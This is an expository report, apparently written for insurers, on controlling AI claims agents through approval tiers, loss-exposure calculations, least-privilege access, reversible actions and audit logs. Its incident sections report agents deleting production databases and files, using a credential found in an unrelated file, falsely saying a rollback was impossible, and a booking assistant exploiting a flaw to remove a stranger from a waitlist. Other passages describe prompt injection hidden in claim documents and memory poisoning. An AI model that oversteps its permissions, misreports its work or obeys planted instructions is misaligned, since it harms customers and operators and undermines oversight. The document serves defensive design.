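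- In Tier 2, an analyst must countersign. This covers actions of medium impact, reversible steps to contain an attack, and drafts of notices to regulators.
- In Tier 3, a named person must give explicit approval and record the reason. This covers actions that are severe, hard to reverse, binding towards a regulator or felt by customers.

In one example, an agent flags an email requesting a transfer of €184,000 as a possible impersonation of a client. It rates the severity as medium and its confidence as 0.71, so the case falls into Tier 2. The workflow stops until an analyst countersigns. The agent recommends holding the payment and drafting a notice to the regulator, both of which the firm can reverse.

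An insurer can't use the scheme unchanged, because every claim payment affects a customer and would fall into Tier 3. It could instead separate payments by size and direction, and review a sample of some autonomous actions afterwards. The scores below are illustrative, and an insurer would replace them with its own.

| Action of the small-claims agent | Impact | Likelihood of error | Reversibility | Rule |
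|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice or fetch a policy | Low | Low | Full | Autonomous |
| Pay a covered claim in full, up to €1,000, to the account on file | Medium | Medium | Partial | Autonomous, with later review of a sample |
| Pay more than €1,000 | High | Medium | Partial | Countersigned |
| Save a note that guides later claims | Medium | Medium | Full, once somebody notices | Countersigned |
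| Reduce or refuse a claim | High for the customer | Medium | Poor if the customer doesn't complain | Named approval with a reason |
| Change a customer's bank details | High | Low, but attractive to fraudsters | Poor | Named approval with a reason |

The rule for saved notes follows Fatouros and colleagues, who require at least a countersignature before an agent changes the memory it uses in later work. Without a countersignature, a fraudster who got one false statement into the memory could influence every later claim.

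The weak point of their design is that the main agent itself assigns actions to tiers, based partly on its own confidence. If the agent is confident but wrong, an action that needs review could therefore go ahead without it. The six agencies advise instead that the people who design or operate the system should decide when it needs human approval. Fatouros and colleagues propose testing the agent's choices against labelled examples, with a pass mark of 0.9 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that is averaged across the tiers and has a maximum of 1. An agent could pass and still assign some actions that need a named approver to a lower tier. They have not yet run the test or tried the design in live operation.

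The tiers themselves are sound, and an insurer can keep them while setting the assignment in a table the agent cannot edit. The agent may ask for more human control than the table requires, but never less. Software outside the model has to enforce the table.

### Whether agents should handle claims at all

The agencies would let agents do much less than many insurers want. They write that organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and should never give an agent broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest considering simpler solutions first, including dropping a task that has little value.

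The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners are mainly concerned that an agent can go wrong in more ways than ordinary software. In prompt injection, for example, someone hides instructions in a document, message or web page, and an agent that reads them may obey. Claims agents are exposed to this because they routinely read documents from strangers. Each tool an agent can use also gives attackers something more to exploit. The agencies say testing offers limited reassurance, because current methods can miss critical flaws and agents may behave differently when evaluated. Until the methods mature, they want organisations to prioritise reversibility and containing risk over efficiency.

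It is hard to say whether this rules out a small-claims agent, because the agencies set no threshold for "low-risk" or "sensitive". A claim for AUD 250 of spoiled food is low-risk for the insurer, but the file contains a home address and bank details. The agencies also recommend that a person approve high-stakes actions even after several agents have agreed on them, which would be pointless if agents were never involved in such actions. The most coherent reading is that the task as a whole should be low-risk, with people approving the occasional high-stakes step within it.

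Krantz, an adviser at the research firm Datos Insights, writes that leading insurers have stopped asking whether a person should approve each decision and now ask what limits to set on the agent. This describes what some insurers do, but it doesn't prove that the limits work.

The most useful published figures come from Allianz, which fully automated 49.7% of pet insurance claims in Germany in 2025 and paid simple ones within a few hours. An agent probably did not do this work. Allianz describes software that extracts the text of an invoice, AI models that check fields such as the date and policy number against the policy, and staff who handle uncertain cases. Allianz's *The Top 10 Questions and Answers* adds that employees regularly check a sample and that a person takes over whenever a customer complains. The German figures therefore show that customers and staff can tolerate automatic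 payment of small claims, but they tell us little about agents that choose their own steps.

The Australian system does use agents. Allianz launched it in July 2025 to handle claims for food that spoils during power cuts, which surge after storms. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes seven agents, each with a narrow job. One plans the work and another monitors data security. Others check that the policy covers the loss, that there was bad weather and that nothing suggests fraud. A sixth calculates the payment, and the last summarises everything for a claims handler within five minutes of the customer filing the claim. According to Allianz, the total time for claims under AUD 500 fell from around seven days to less than one day, and experienced handlers take over claims that might be rejected.

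Allianz's accounts of the system don't quite match. In November 2025, Allianz wrote that "payout decisions are never automated" and that a person makes each one. Its later account mentions handlers only for possible rejections, which could mean a change of practice or just a shorter description. The earlier account also put the old processing time at four days or more, not seven. Allianz Australia (2026) was more cautious, describing a pilot with the "potential" to cut times by around 80%. None of these accounts includes an error rate, though Allianz presumably knows it, since it has dashboards that compare the AI's output with actual outcomes.

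If a handler approves every payment, the Australian system comes close to what the agencies recommend: small sums, little sensitive data and a person with the final say. It also suggests that an insurer can keep human approval and still gain most of the speed. The agents finish in minutes, so customers presumably spend most of the remaining hours waiting for a handler, which is still far better than waiting a week.

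Accounts of Allianz's agents disagree more sharply. *Allianz Partners transforms claims, targeting €300M in profit uplift*, published by the supplier Otera, describes agents at Allianz's travel and assistance subsidiary that carry out whole processes without human intervention, while staff deal with exceptions. InsureTech Connect, an events company, says in a webinar advertisement that the product cut the time per claim from 29 days to 3.5. Both sources are promotional, but Otera's description is still hard to reconcile with Allianz's statement that employees remain the final decision-makers in critical cases, unless very few cases count as critical. "Human in the loop" evidently can mean either approving every payment or checking a few later, so an insurer should state which it means for each action.

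On this evidence, the agencies are right about health and injury claims. The data are sensitive, a mistake can seriously harm someone, and no insurer has published results that would justify letting an agent decide alone. Their advice seems too strict if it also excludes small property claims, where an insurer can cap its losses in advance.

### Letting the agent pay but not refuse

For those small claims, a good rule is that the agent may pay on its own but must pass any refusal or reduction to a person. An insurer that overpays loses its own money, so it has good reason to look for the mistake. It has less reason to look for wrongful refusals, because the customer bears the loss and the insurer gains. Many customers won't appeal over €300, and some will assume the refusal was correct.

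Lawmakers in several places have reached a similar conclusion. Germany, as described earlier, lets an insurer automate a decision that grants the customer's request. The law also lets an insurer apply binding fee schedules for medical treatment automatically, provided that a customer who gets less than they asked for can demand human intervention, according to activeMind.legal's *§ 37 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*. Since July 2026, Iowa has allowed AI to do a first review of requests for medical treatment, but not to be the sole basis for a denial on grounds of medical necessity, according to the National Law Review. A Florida bill would have gone further by allowing only a qualified person to deny or reduce a claim, according to an analysis on the Florida Senate website. FastDemocracy's *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* shows that the bill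 passed the House in March 2026 and died in a Senate committee eight days later.

The GDV, the German insurers' association, considers the EU's limits on automated decisions too restrictive for mass-market insurance. It wants to replace the ban with a duty to tell customers about the automation and explain the decision on request. That would speed up clear-cut refusals, such as when a customer claims on a policy that expired last year. But it would protect only customers who ask for an explanation, and the others benefit most from the rule that an agent may pay claims but not refuse them.

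The rule has to cover actions that deny a customer money without being called refusals, such as asking for a fourth photograph, closing a claim as incomplete or valuing a €400 carpet at €150. Delay matters too. If the agent sends claims from one neighbourhood to staff more often than claims from elsewhere, those customers wait longer, even if they are all eventually paid.

An agent that may only pay claims or ask for help exposes the insurer to overpayment and fraud. It will pay some claims that a careful handler would have reduced. Fraudsters may also work out that the insurer pays claims below a certain amount within hours, and submit many just under it. The fair comparison is with current practice. According to InsureTech Connect, insurers already pay claims below a threshold without checking them. Human handlers also overpay, and Allianz expects its Insurance Copilot, an AI assistant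 for handlers, to save money partly by pointing out what they miss.

### Calculating the exposure

An insurer can estimate how much it might lose before anybody notices that its agent is making mistakes:

exposure = claims per day × error rate × payment cap × days until detection

Suppose an agent pays 1,000 claims a day, 2% of the payments are wrong, no payment can exceed AUD 500, and the insurer takes three days to discover the problem. The agent makes 20 wrong payments a day, worth at most AUD 10,000 in total, so the exposure over three days is AUD 30,000. The actual loss would usually be smaller, because most payments are below the cap and the customer was often owed part of the money.

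| Situation | Claims per day | Error rate | Cap (AUD) | Days | Exposure (AUD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 2% | 500 | 3 | 30,000 |
| The agent makes half as many errors | 1,000 | 1% | 500 | 3 | 15,000 |
| The insurer lowers the cap | 1,000 | 2% | 200 | 3 | 12,000 |
| The insurer notices within a day | 1,000 | 2% | 500 | 1 | 10,000 |
| A storm multiplies the claims | 5,000 | 2% | 500 | 3 | 150,000 |
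| Fraudsters find a weakness | 1,000 | 20% | 500 | 3 | 300,000 |
| Nobody notices for a month | 1,000 | 2% | 500 | 30 | 300,000 |

Halving any one factor halves the exposure, but the insurer controls some factors better than others. It can set the cap exactly, though a lower cap sends more claims to staff. With a cap of AUD 200, a household that lost AUD 250 of food would have to wait for a handler.

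The error rate is only an estimate. If an insurer tests the agent on 200 claims and finds four errors, the measured rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 5%, which puts the exposure between AUD 7,500 and AUD 75,000. The rate will also change once people try to exploit the agent. If fraudsters found a weakness during a storm, the exposure would reach AUD 1.5 million.

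How quickly staff detect a problem depends largely on how many payments they check. If they review 50 random payments a day and 2% are wrong, they have a 64% chance of drawing at least one wrong payment on the first day and a 95% chance within three days. They will detect the problem only if they recognise the error and treat it as a possible pattern instead of just correcting that claim.

The same arithmetic helps to decide where prior approval is worth the money. If a handler costs AUD 60 an hour and needs ten minutes per claim, approving all 1,000 claims would cost AUD 10,000 a day. That is the most the wrong payments could cost, so the insurer would do better to check a sample. With a cap of AUD 5,000, the wrong payments could cost up to AUD 100,000 a day, and approval would pay for itself if handlers caught more than a tenth of that. The calculation counts only money that the insurer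 pays out by mistake, so it doesn't apply to refusals or leaked medical records, where somebody else bears most of the harm.

### Scope that grows and small actions that add up

An insurer can do all this well at launch and still lose control later, because insurers tend to give agents new work. Allianz limited its Australian system to spoiled food and had it running in under 100 days. By November 2025, it was exploring the same approach for travel delays, simple motor claims and property damage. Reusing the agents makes commercial sense, but the scores for the original task don't apply to the new ones. A weather check that exposes a false claim for spoiled food doesn't help verify a claim for a dented car door, and a motor claim may involve an injured third party. If the cap also rises from AUD 500 to AUD 5,000, the exposure rises from AUD 30,000 to AUD 300,000 even if the agent is just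 as accurate.

A tool may well be less accurate on a new task. Allianz built its Insurance Copilot for motor claims, later extended it to property claims, and had to tune it for each type. Scanned documents in health claims were still causing problems when Allianz updated its account in November 2026. Users can also widen a tool's scope without any formal decision. The developers meant the Copilot for complex claims, but handlers soon began using it to draft emails, a harmless use that nobody had planned.

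The six agencies describe a worse case, in which an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance system, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at launch. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's access, and changes contracts and approves payments without raising an alert. The log looks normal because a trusted agent performed every action.

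Organisations should require a new assessment whenever an agent gets a new tool, data source, type of claim or customer group, a higher cap or a different model, or when another agent starts to depend on it. Fatouros and colleagues build part of this into their software. Staff can install an extension that requests new tools or wider access, but it stays switched off until an operator approves it and the system records the approval.

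A large action can also avoid the tier limits if it is split into smaller ones. With a limit of €1,000, an agent could make five payments of €900 on one claim and pay out €4,500 without asking anybody. This might happen because of a fault, or because a fraudster split one invoice into five. The same problem applies to reading data, where looking up one policy is routine but looking up 50,000 amounts to copying the customer database. Most tier schemes, including the one from Fatouros and colleagues, classify actions one at a time and would miss both the split payments and the mass lookups.

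Insurers therefore also need limits on totals per claim, per customer, per bank account and per day. An action that would exceed one of these limits should move to a higher tier, however small the action is. A daily limit also reduces the loss in the worst case, in which an attacker controls the agent and every payment is wrong. In the example above, 1,000 wrong payments a day at the full AUD 500 would cost AUD 1.5 million over three days, while a daily limit of AUD 300,000 would cap the loss at AUD 900,000.

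Limits on totals won't catch small errors at the customer's expense. If the agent at the insurer with 2,000 claims a day deducted €5 too much from each, it would withhold €10,000 a day, or €2.5 million over 250 working days. Hardly anyone would complain about €5. Each excess deduction technically needs a person's approval, but the agent wouldn't request it because it wouldn't detect the error. To find the error, the insurer would have to recalculate a sample of payments that looked correct.

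## Limiting what an agent can reach and making its actions reversible

A payment cap or an approval rule protects an insurer only if the agent has no way around it. PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses, learned this in April 2026, when a coding agent ran into a login problem in the company's test environment. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the firm that hosts PocketOS's systems. It searched for a credential that would let it do this and found one in an unrelated file, where someone had stored it for managing web addresses. The deletion took nine seconds and removed both the live customer database and the backups, which were on the same volume.

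The agent's instructions included a rule against running destructive commands unless the user requested them. When asked about it afterwards, the agent quoted the rule and wrote that it had broken it. By then, customers were arriving to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of who they were.

Abdelwahab, who works at Railway, writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company later recovered the data. Abdelwahab also writes that Railway offered credentials with narrower permissions but didn't make the choice obvious, while Crane writes that it offered none. Either way, a credential for managing web addresses could delete a production database, and several ordinary controls would have prevented that.

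### Setting up the agent's access

The first control is to give each agent its own identity in the firm's login system. If the small-claims agent logs in as a handler or shares an account with other software, the payment system can't distinguish between them, and the insurer can't revoke the agent's access without also revoking access for the handler or the other software. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies advise giving each agent its own cryptographic keys, keeping a register of agents and refusing access to unregistered ones.

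Most login systems make it awkward to limit an agent's access because they assume that every user is an employee with a job description. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes an agent that checks applicants' identities for a US consumer credit product. The firm had no procedure for giving an agent a narrow role, so it used accounts with far more access than any single task required. Nobody had abused the accounts, but reviewers found permissions that no one could justify, which counts against a regulated firm even if nothing has gone wrong.

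The PocketOS credential was long-lived and sat in a file the agent could read. It is safer to keep credentials in the harness, where the model can't read them, and to issue a new credential for each claim, set to expire after perhaps fifteen minutes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that a credential can still outlast its task. The harness should therefore also cancel the credential when the claim closes.

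Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. The task changes with every claim, so software has to check each call rather than approve the agent once when it starts. In the six agencies' example of one-time approval, a customer-support agent gets broad access at start-up, and an attacker takes over a scheduling component that it uses. Because the system relies on the original approval, the attacker can reach account-management functions and then the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. When the small-claims agent requests a policy, the software should therefore check both that claims agents may read policies and that this policy belongs to the claim now open. The July 2026 version of MCP supports part of this by letting an agent start with narrow access and request more when an operation needs it.

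An allow-list names the tools and connectors the agent may use and blocks everything else. It should also specify versions, because a supplier can change what a connector does, or the description the model reads, without any change to the insurer's own code. The agencies warn that models choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, so the insurer should review even a new description.

An isolated workspace, or sandbox, contains only the files and network connections the task requires. Telling an agent to stay in one folder doesn't isolate it. In September 2026, Claude Code reportedly deleted about 48,000 of a developer's files in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* also treats the incident as an allegation. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that the developer had told the agent to change only a test copy. A directory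 junction, a Windows link that makes one folder appear inside another, led the agent to misjudge where the copy ended. The developer's setup lacked a workspace with no route to the real files, such as a separate virtual machine.

Test and production systems need the same separation, with different accounts and no shared credentials. In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor, during a freeze on changes, then wrongly told him that a rollback was impossible. The agent could write to live data while developing the application, and Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones. Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that a year later a coding agent running on a much newer model mistook a production database for the test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only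 part of the data. Better models evidently haven't removed the need for separation. An agent with only test credentials can make the same mistake without affecting customer records.

Finally, the insurer limits how much the agent can spend and how often it can call other software. A handler might open 60 policies a day, whereas an agent can open 60 in a few seconds, so a limit that staff would not need becomes important for an agent. When an agent reaches a limit, the software should stop it and alert someone, because a fault can continue all night if the software only slows the agent down.

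### Where to check each call

Once the insurer has decided what the agent may do, it has to choose where to enforce those limits. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and identified six places to do so.

| Where the check sits | What it can enforce | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Next to the model | Which tools the model may request, and with what inputs | Calls that reach a tool by another route |
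| In the harness | Rules that depend on the task and on earlier steps | Anything outside that harness |
| In a wrapper around each tool | Limits on inputs, such as a maximum payment | Hidden side effects of the tool |
| At a gateway or tool server | Access to particular records and operations | Permitted calls that serve the wrong task or follow a malicious document |
| In the sandbox or operating system | Access to files, networks and programs | A wrong payment through a permitted connection |
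| In the business system itself | The ordinary permissions of the account | Misuse by an agent with a valid account, because the system often can't tell whom the agent is acting for |

A check near the model has the most information about the task, but the agent can avoid it more easily. The payment system can refuse any payment, but it has no record of the suspicious invoice the model has just read. An insurer therefore needs at least two checks. The harness can confirm that a payment belongs to the open claim, and the payment system can enforce the €1,000 cap even if the harness fails.

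A check in the business system would have prevented the best-known Australian incident. In August 2026 a man asked an AI assistant to book him a place in a gym class. The assistant found a flaw in the gym's software that let it book classes months earlier than the rules allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list, which he hadn't asked it to do (Sharma, 2026, *AI agent hacks gym booking system*). The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the cyber security centre's parent agency, said in a notice the day after the news broke that the agent couldn't reverse the removal. KOTA's *AI agent hacks gym system to move up waitlist* (2026) traces the flaw to the system's authorisation checks. The gym's system should have refused to let one customer alter another's place. The agent also didn't need anyone's approval for an action that affected a stranger.

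Insurers should also read that notice from the gym's point of view, because customers' own AI assistants will use online claims portals, and some will try inputs that no customer would have thought of.

The survey also compares three ways of giving an agent authority. The agent can carry a credential, which is simple but offers little protection if someone misleads the agent. A person can approve each action, which works only while that person pays attention. Or, on every call, the server can check both the agent and the user it acts for. The third design is the most thorough, but all the systems involved must exchange that information in a common form, and few do. For example, Amazon's agent platform, Bedrock Agents, checks every call against the agent's role, but the role doesn't identify the customer or employee behind the request. Surapani and colleagues base this account of Bedrock Agents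 on Amazon's documentation rather than on tests.

They recommend matching controls to risk, with narrow credentials for harmless reads, server checks for medium-risk operations and a person's approval for payments, deletions and external messages. Applied strictly, this would require a handler to approve every €50 claim payment. Requiring approval is reasonable for payments in general, but an insurer that caps each payment and can cancel it for a few hours afterwards has reduced the risk enough to rely on server checks for small ones.

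None of the reviewed designs can properly limit what an agent learns by combining permitted sources. For example, an agent that may read a claimant's address, travel dates and list of valuables can work out when and where those valuables will be left unattended. An insurer can reduce this risk by having each tool return fewer fields, but no product on the market yet solves the problem.

### Instructions hidden in a claimant's document

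Prompt injection is the main reason to put these checks outside the model. A claimant might upload a plumber's invoice with hidden text, too pale for a person to notice, that instructs the model to approve the claim and skip the fraud check. The model receives the invoice's text alongside its real instructions and cannot reliably distinguish between them, so it may follow the hidden instruction.

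The damage depends on what the agent can access. A claimant may see only their own claim, but if the agent can read every policy, a successful instruction might get it to put a neighbour's details in a letter. This is the "confused deputy" problem, in which a user with few rights acts through a program with many. The policy database returns the records because the request is valid and comes from a trusted agent. This can also happen without a hidden document. In one of the six agencies' examples, an employee without administrator rights asks a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it.

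To prevent this, the insurer should limit each request to what the agent and the person it serves are both allowed to do. The harness, rather than the model, should attach the claim number to every call, so the policy tool returns only the policy linked to that claim. An instruction to fetch the neighbour's policy then fails even if the model follows it.

Surapani and colleagues describe a similar case. A user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one calendar invitation contains a request to email the user's salary to an outside address. The software blocks the salary lookup and the email without having to recognise the invitation as an attack, because the task allowed only reading the calendar and the request came from an untrusted source.

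Defences that rely on recognising or resisting an attack are much less dependable. Developers can filter documents for suspicious instructions, mark documents as data for the model, and train models to give their operator's instructions priority. These measures reduce the success rate, but Surapani and colleagues conclude that none eliminates the attack. Even a low success rate is a problem when an attacker can try repeatedly. If a hidden instruction works 1% of the time, a fraudster who submits 100 documents containing one has a 63% chance of at least one success.

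Published success rates for defences can also be too optimistic. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked twelve published defences with methods adapted to each one. Most failed more than 90% of the time, although the majority had originally reported failure rates near zero. That work is over a year old, and newer models may resist attacks better. An insurer should still ask whether a supplier's figures come from tests in which the attackers knew the defence and could adapt to it.

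Stronger designs restrict what a document can influence. CaMeL, a research system, has the agent write its plan from the user's request before it reads anything untrusted, and special software then carries out the plan. A malicious document can supply false data but can't add a step. In its designers' tests on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks, an agent using CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, against 84% without it. Surapani and colleagues complain that most studies don't report this kind of reduction in task completion, which matters because a defence that blocks everything would get a perfect security score.

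Guda and colleagues report a simpler version from live use. Their agent never reads an applicant's documents. Separate software extracts the required fields, removes personal details and free text, and passes on the rest. An insurer could pass on only the date, trade and total from an invoice. An attacker can still put a crafted value in one of those fields. Documents that don't fit the expected fields must go to a person, so an insurer with many unusual invoices would automate less. Guda and colleagues describe a single deployment, which they built themselves, and don't report how often attacks succeeded.

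Surapani and colleagues cite research in which agents were sometimes more vulnerable to false entries in their memory than to direct attacks, because they treated the entries as established facts. This is a reason for a handler to countersign the small-claims agent's notes.

### Undoing what an agent has done

Some wrong actions will pass every check, so the insurer also needs ways to reverse them. For files, the simplest is versioned storage, which keeps the old copy whenever something changes or deletes a file. In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Cross reports that the files survived because Dropbox kept earlier versions where the agent couldn't reach them. The setup lacked a limit on deletion, even though renumbering pages doesn't require deleting anything.

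Backups need the same protection. An agent's account should have no permission to delete them, and they should be in a different account from the original data, with a retention period that even an administrator can't shorten. As far as PocketOS's founder could tell, its backups lacked this protection, although Railway turned out to have other copies. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. By then PocketOS had restored a three-month-old copy and was rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. An insurer should practise restoring its data and time how long it takes.

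Restoring a whole database also erases correct work. If an agent starts corrupting claims at 10:00 and the insurer notices at 16:00, going back to the 10:00 copy removes six hours of everyone else's work. Keeping a history of each record is better, because staff can then reverse only the agent's changes. This requires the agent to have its own identity, since otherwise staff can't tell its changes from anyone else's.

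Other methods catch the mistake before it takes effect. In a dry run, the program reports what a command would do without doing it. If an agent means to close 12 duplicate claims and the dry run lists 12,000, the error is obvious. The real command should then fail if it would affect more records than the dry run listed. With staged writes, the agent puts its changes in a holding area, and a person or a separate program checks them before they reach the system of record. Soft deletion hides data for a set period before erasing it. Railway already did this for 48 hours when a person deleted a volume through its website, but not when a program sent the same command. After the PocketOS incident, it extended the delay to commands sent by programs. Any firm with an undo feature should check that it also works for agents, since they rarely use the screen where people would click undo.

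For payments, the equivalent is delayed release. The agent requests the payment, and the payment system waits two hours before sending it. Staff can cancel it at no cost during that time. An instant euro transfer, by contrast, arrives within ten seconds, and the insurer may need the recipient's cooperation to get the money back. The delay helps only if a person or an automated system checks the payment for errors before it is sent.

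Some actions cannot be undone, such as sending a letter or showing someone another customer's personal data. An insurer can withdraw a report of suspected fraud, but the police or other insurers may already have acted on it. For such actions, the agent should prepare a draft for a person to send, or at least use a fixed template and a delay.

### The small-claims agent's permissions, line by line

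The table turns these controls into a permission list for an agent that handles 2,000 claims a day. The figures are illustrative.

| Action | Permission | Limit and where to enforce it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read uploaded documents | Extracted fields only | Extraction runs in a sandbox without internet access | Nothing to undo |
| Fetch a policy | Yes | The policy tool returns only the policy linked to the open claim, without medical or family details | Impossible if data leaks |
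| Search all policies | No | The agent has no such tool | – |
| Add an assessment to the claim file | Yes | The claims system accepts new entries but no edits or deletions | Mark the entry as withdrawn |
| Request a payment | Up to €1,000 per claim in total | The payment system pays only to the account on file, with a limit of €150,000 an hour | Cancel within two hours |
| Change bank details | Propose only | A named handler makes the change after contacting the customer | Restore the old details, though payments may have gone out |
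| Reduce or refuse a claim | Draft only | The claims system requires a handler's approval and reason | Reopen the claim and apologise |
| Send a letter | Two templates: a request for documents and a payment notice | The mail system uses the address on file and waits an hour | Cancel within the hour |
| Save a note for later claims | Propose only | A handler countersigns | Restore the previous version |
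| Delete records or backups | No | The agent's account lacks the permission | – |
| Change its own tools, permissions or logs | No | A separate administrator account controls them | – |

In the burst-pipe claim, the harness issues a credential for that claim alone. The agent receives the invoice total of €430 and fetches the only policy it can access. It requests a payment, and the payment system subtracts the €100 excess itself, so an arithmetic error by the model can't change the amount. The system then holds the €330 for two hours. The credential expires when the claim closes, and the agent starts the next claim with no access to this one.

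The hourly limit and the delay together reduce how much an attacker could steal. With an average payment of €500 and a ten-hour working day, the agent normally pays about €100,000 an hour, so a limit of €150,000 leaves room for a busy morning. If an attacker took control of the agent and staff noticed within two hours, they could cancel all the attacker's payments. If they took five hours, the payments from the first three hours would have gone out, a loss of up to €450,000. After a storm, the agent would reach the limit quickly and stop paying, and a manager would have to decide whether to raise the limit.

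The rows marked "No" are easy to check. A member of the security team can log in with the agent's credential, try each forbidden action and confirm that the system refuses it. The payment row is harder to check, because a payment within the limits can still be fraudulent. If a fraudster submits a convincing false invoice for €900 under their own policy, with or without a hidden instruction, the agent's existing access allows it to pay the claim, and the account on file belongs to the fraudster.

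## Designing the interaction log

An interaction log is the time-ordered record of prompts, data read, tool calls, outputs and human decisions in an agent's work. Suppose an agent pays a convincing false invoice, and an investigator looks into it eight months later. She needs to know which document the agent read, what it concluded from it and which rule allowed the payment. She can find out only if the insurer decided before launch to log those things.

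*ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) sorts faults in AI systems' logs into five kinds: missing events, missing fields, deletion within six months, logging by hand or only for a sample, and no link to the version of the system. It finds that most of these faults come from choices developers make before launch. An insurer that corrects those choices later still can't recover details of earlier claims that it failed to record.

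### Choosing the fields

It is easiest to choose the fields by starting from the questions that customers, auditors and supervisors ask.

| Question | Fields the log needs |
|---|---|
| What happened? | Type and time of each event; tool name, arguments, and result or error |
| On whose authority? | The agent's identity, the credential, the claim or employee it acted for, and the permission rule that applied |
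| Using which data? | Identifier and version of each record or document, and when the agent read it |
| With which software? | Versions of the model, the harness, the instructions and the tool list |
| Who approved it? | The handler's identity, what was on the screen, the decision, the reason and the time |
| Why this result? | The facts found, the source of each, and the rule and calculation applied to them |
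| What took effect? | The amount paid, the bank's confirmation, and any cancellation or reversal |

Developers easily forget the last row because a tool's response looks like the final outcome. When the payment system returns "accepted", it has only placed the payment in its two-hour queue, where a handler can still cancel it. The insurer has to add the later events from the payment system to the log.

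Refused requests belong in the log too. If a claims agent suddenly tries to open other customers' policies, it has probably read a malicious document, and the refusals may be the only sign of the attack. The design by Fatouros and colleagues logs every denied request with the rule it broke. According to Anthropic, Claude Code records a tool's result only if the tool ran, and it records rejected calls in a separate event. A firm that collects only the results would miss every rejection.

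Guda and colleagues write one log entry before a tool runs and another when it finishes. If the harness crashes in between, the second entry will be missing, and staff can check whether the action, such as a payment, went through.

Their agent for checking credit applicants also shows why document versions matter. The compliance team dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score, but nobody had yet approved the new policy document for the agent's use. The agent kept applying the old one, so customers went through a check they no longer needed. The firm's monitoring missed the problem, and internal audit found it. For each policy lookup, the deployment records the document's identifier, the time and a hash, a short code that changes if the text changes. A claims log needs the same details for policy terms, because "household terms" could mean any of several editions.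 The insurer can then list every customer whose claim the agent assessed under the wrong edition.

### One claim number across several systems

The events of a single claim are recorded across the harness, the policy database, the payment system and the mail system. Guda and colleagues at first had tool logs that engineers could use but auditors couldn't match to applicants. The firm then required every tool call to carry the case identifier, which was all auditors needed to retrieve the whole chain of calls for a case. The change was expensive because developers had to modify and retest every existing tool. An insurer still building its connectors can avoid this cost by making the claim number a required input from the start.

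The log needs other identifiers. A session identifier marks one run of the agent. A parent identifier links each event to the step that caused it, which matters when one agent gives work to another. A tool-call identifier connects a request with its permission decision and its result.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for the records that software emits about its own operation, has a format for most of this. Its basic unit is the span, which describes one timed operation, such as a database query. All the spans from one piece of work share a trace identifier, and each span carries its parent's identifier, so they form a tree. In the burst-pipe claim, the top span covers the agent's whole run, and each span below it covers one model call or tool use. When the harness contacts the policy server, it can send the trace identifier in a standard header, and the server's spans then join the same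 tree. Claude Code does this for MCP servers it reaches over the web if the firm has switched tracing on.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI give the fields in these spans common names, so a firm can search records from several suppliers in the same way. The names begin with "gen_ai" and cover the supplier, the model requested, the model that replied and the number of tokens. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, recent versions have added tool definitions, MCP calls, document retrieval and multi-step workflows.

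A trace usually covers one run, but a claim may last for weeks. If the agent asks the customer for a clearer invoice and resumes six days later, the claim has two sessions and two traces. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* includes a conversation identifier for developers to fill in when they have it readily available. An insurance claim number has no standard field, so the insurer must add its own and make sure every system copies it.

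The conventions are also still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* marks the format for model calls as "Development", and OpenTelemetry has already renamed the supplier field once. An insurer that will need to read its logs in six years should store the version of the conventions with the logs, or translate the logs into its own field names.

### Debugging traces and decision records

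A trace records operations and their timings as a tree, which can help an engineer find out why a claim took forty seconds or why a tool returned an error. It would do little to help a customer who claimed €430 understand why she received €330. Engineers also often keep only a sample of traces and delete them after a few weeks. That is enough for finding faults, but it doesn't help a customer whose claim fell outside the sample.

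The insurer needs a decision record for every claim, but it can be short. For a water damage claim, it could list the €430 invoice total, the policy clause that covers the damage, the €100 excess, and the named rule that allowed the agent to pay the remaining €330 without approval. Each item should point to its source.

Guda and colleagues found that none of the agent frameworks in their deployment produced a record of this kind without extra software. They needed one because US credit law requires a lender that rejects an applicant to give reasons that accurately describe the factors it considered. The frameworks' logs were adequate for debugging but didn't show which document had contributed which factor. They recorded model calls separately, while the decision was spread over several agents. One fetched documents, another drew conclusions from them, and an orchestrating agent combined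 the results.

To remedy this, they recorded the messages that agents passed to each other. Each agent returned its result in a fixed structure, and the orchestrating agent assembled the outcome and its reasons from those results. Internal reviews then consistently found the records good enough to support refusal notices. Human reviewers' earlier free-form notes were worse, and it was sometimes impossible to reconstruct a decision from them.

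This evidence comes from one deployment, as described by its own builders. They don't name the frameworks they used, and newer versions may do better. The explanation is still convincing, and it applies directly to insurers that use several agents. In Allianz's Australian system, for example, the message in which the weather agent reports a storm to the other agents would be essential evidence. With a single agent, the equivalent evidence is the exchanges between the model and its tools.

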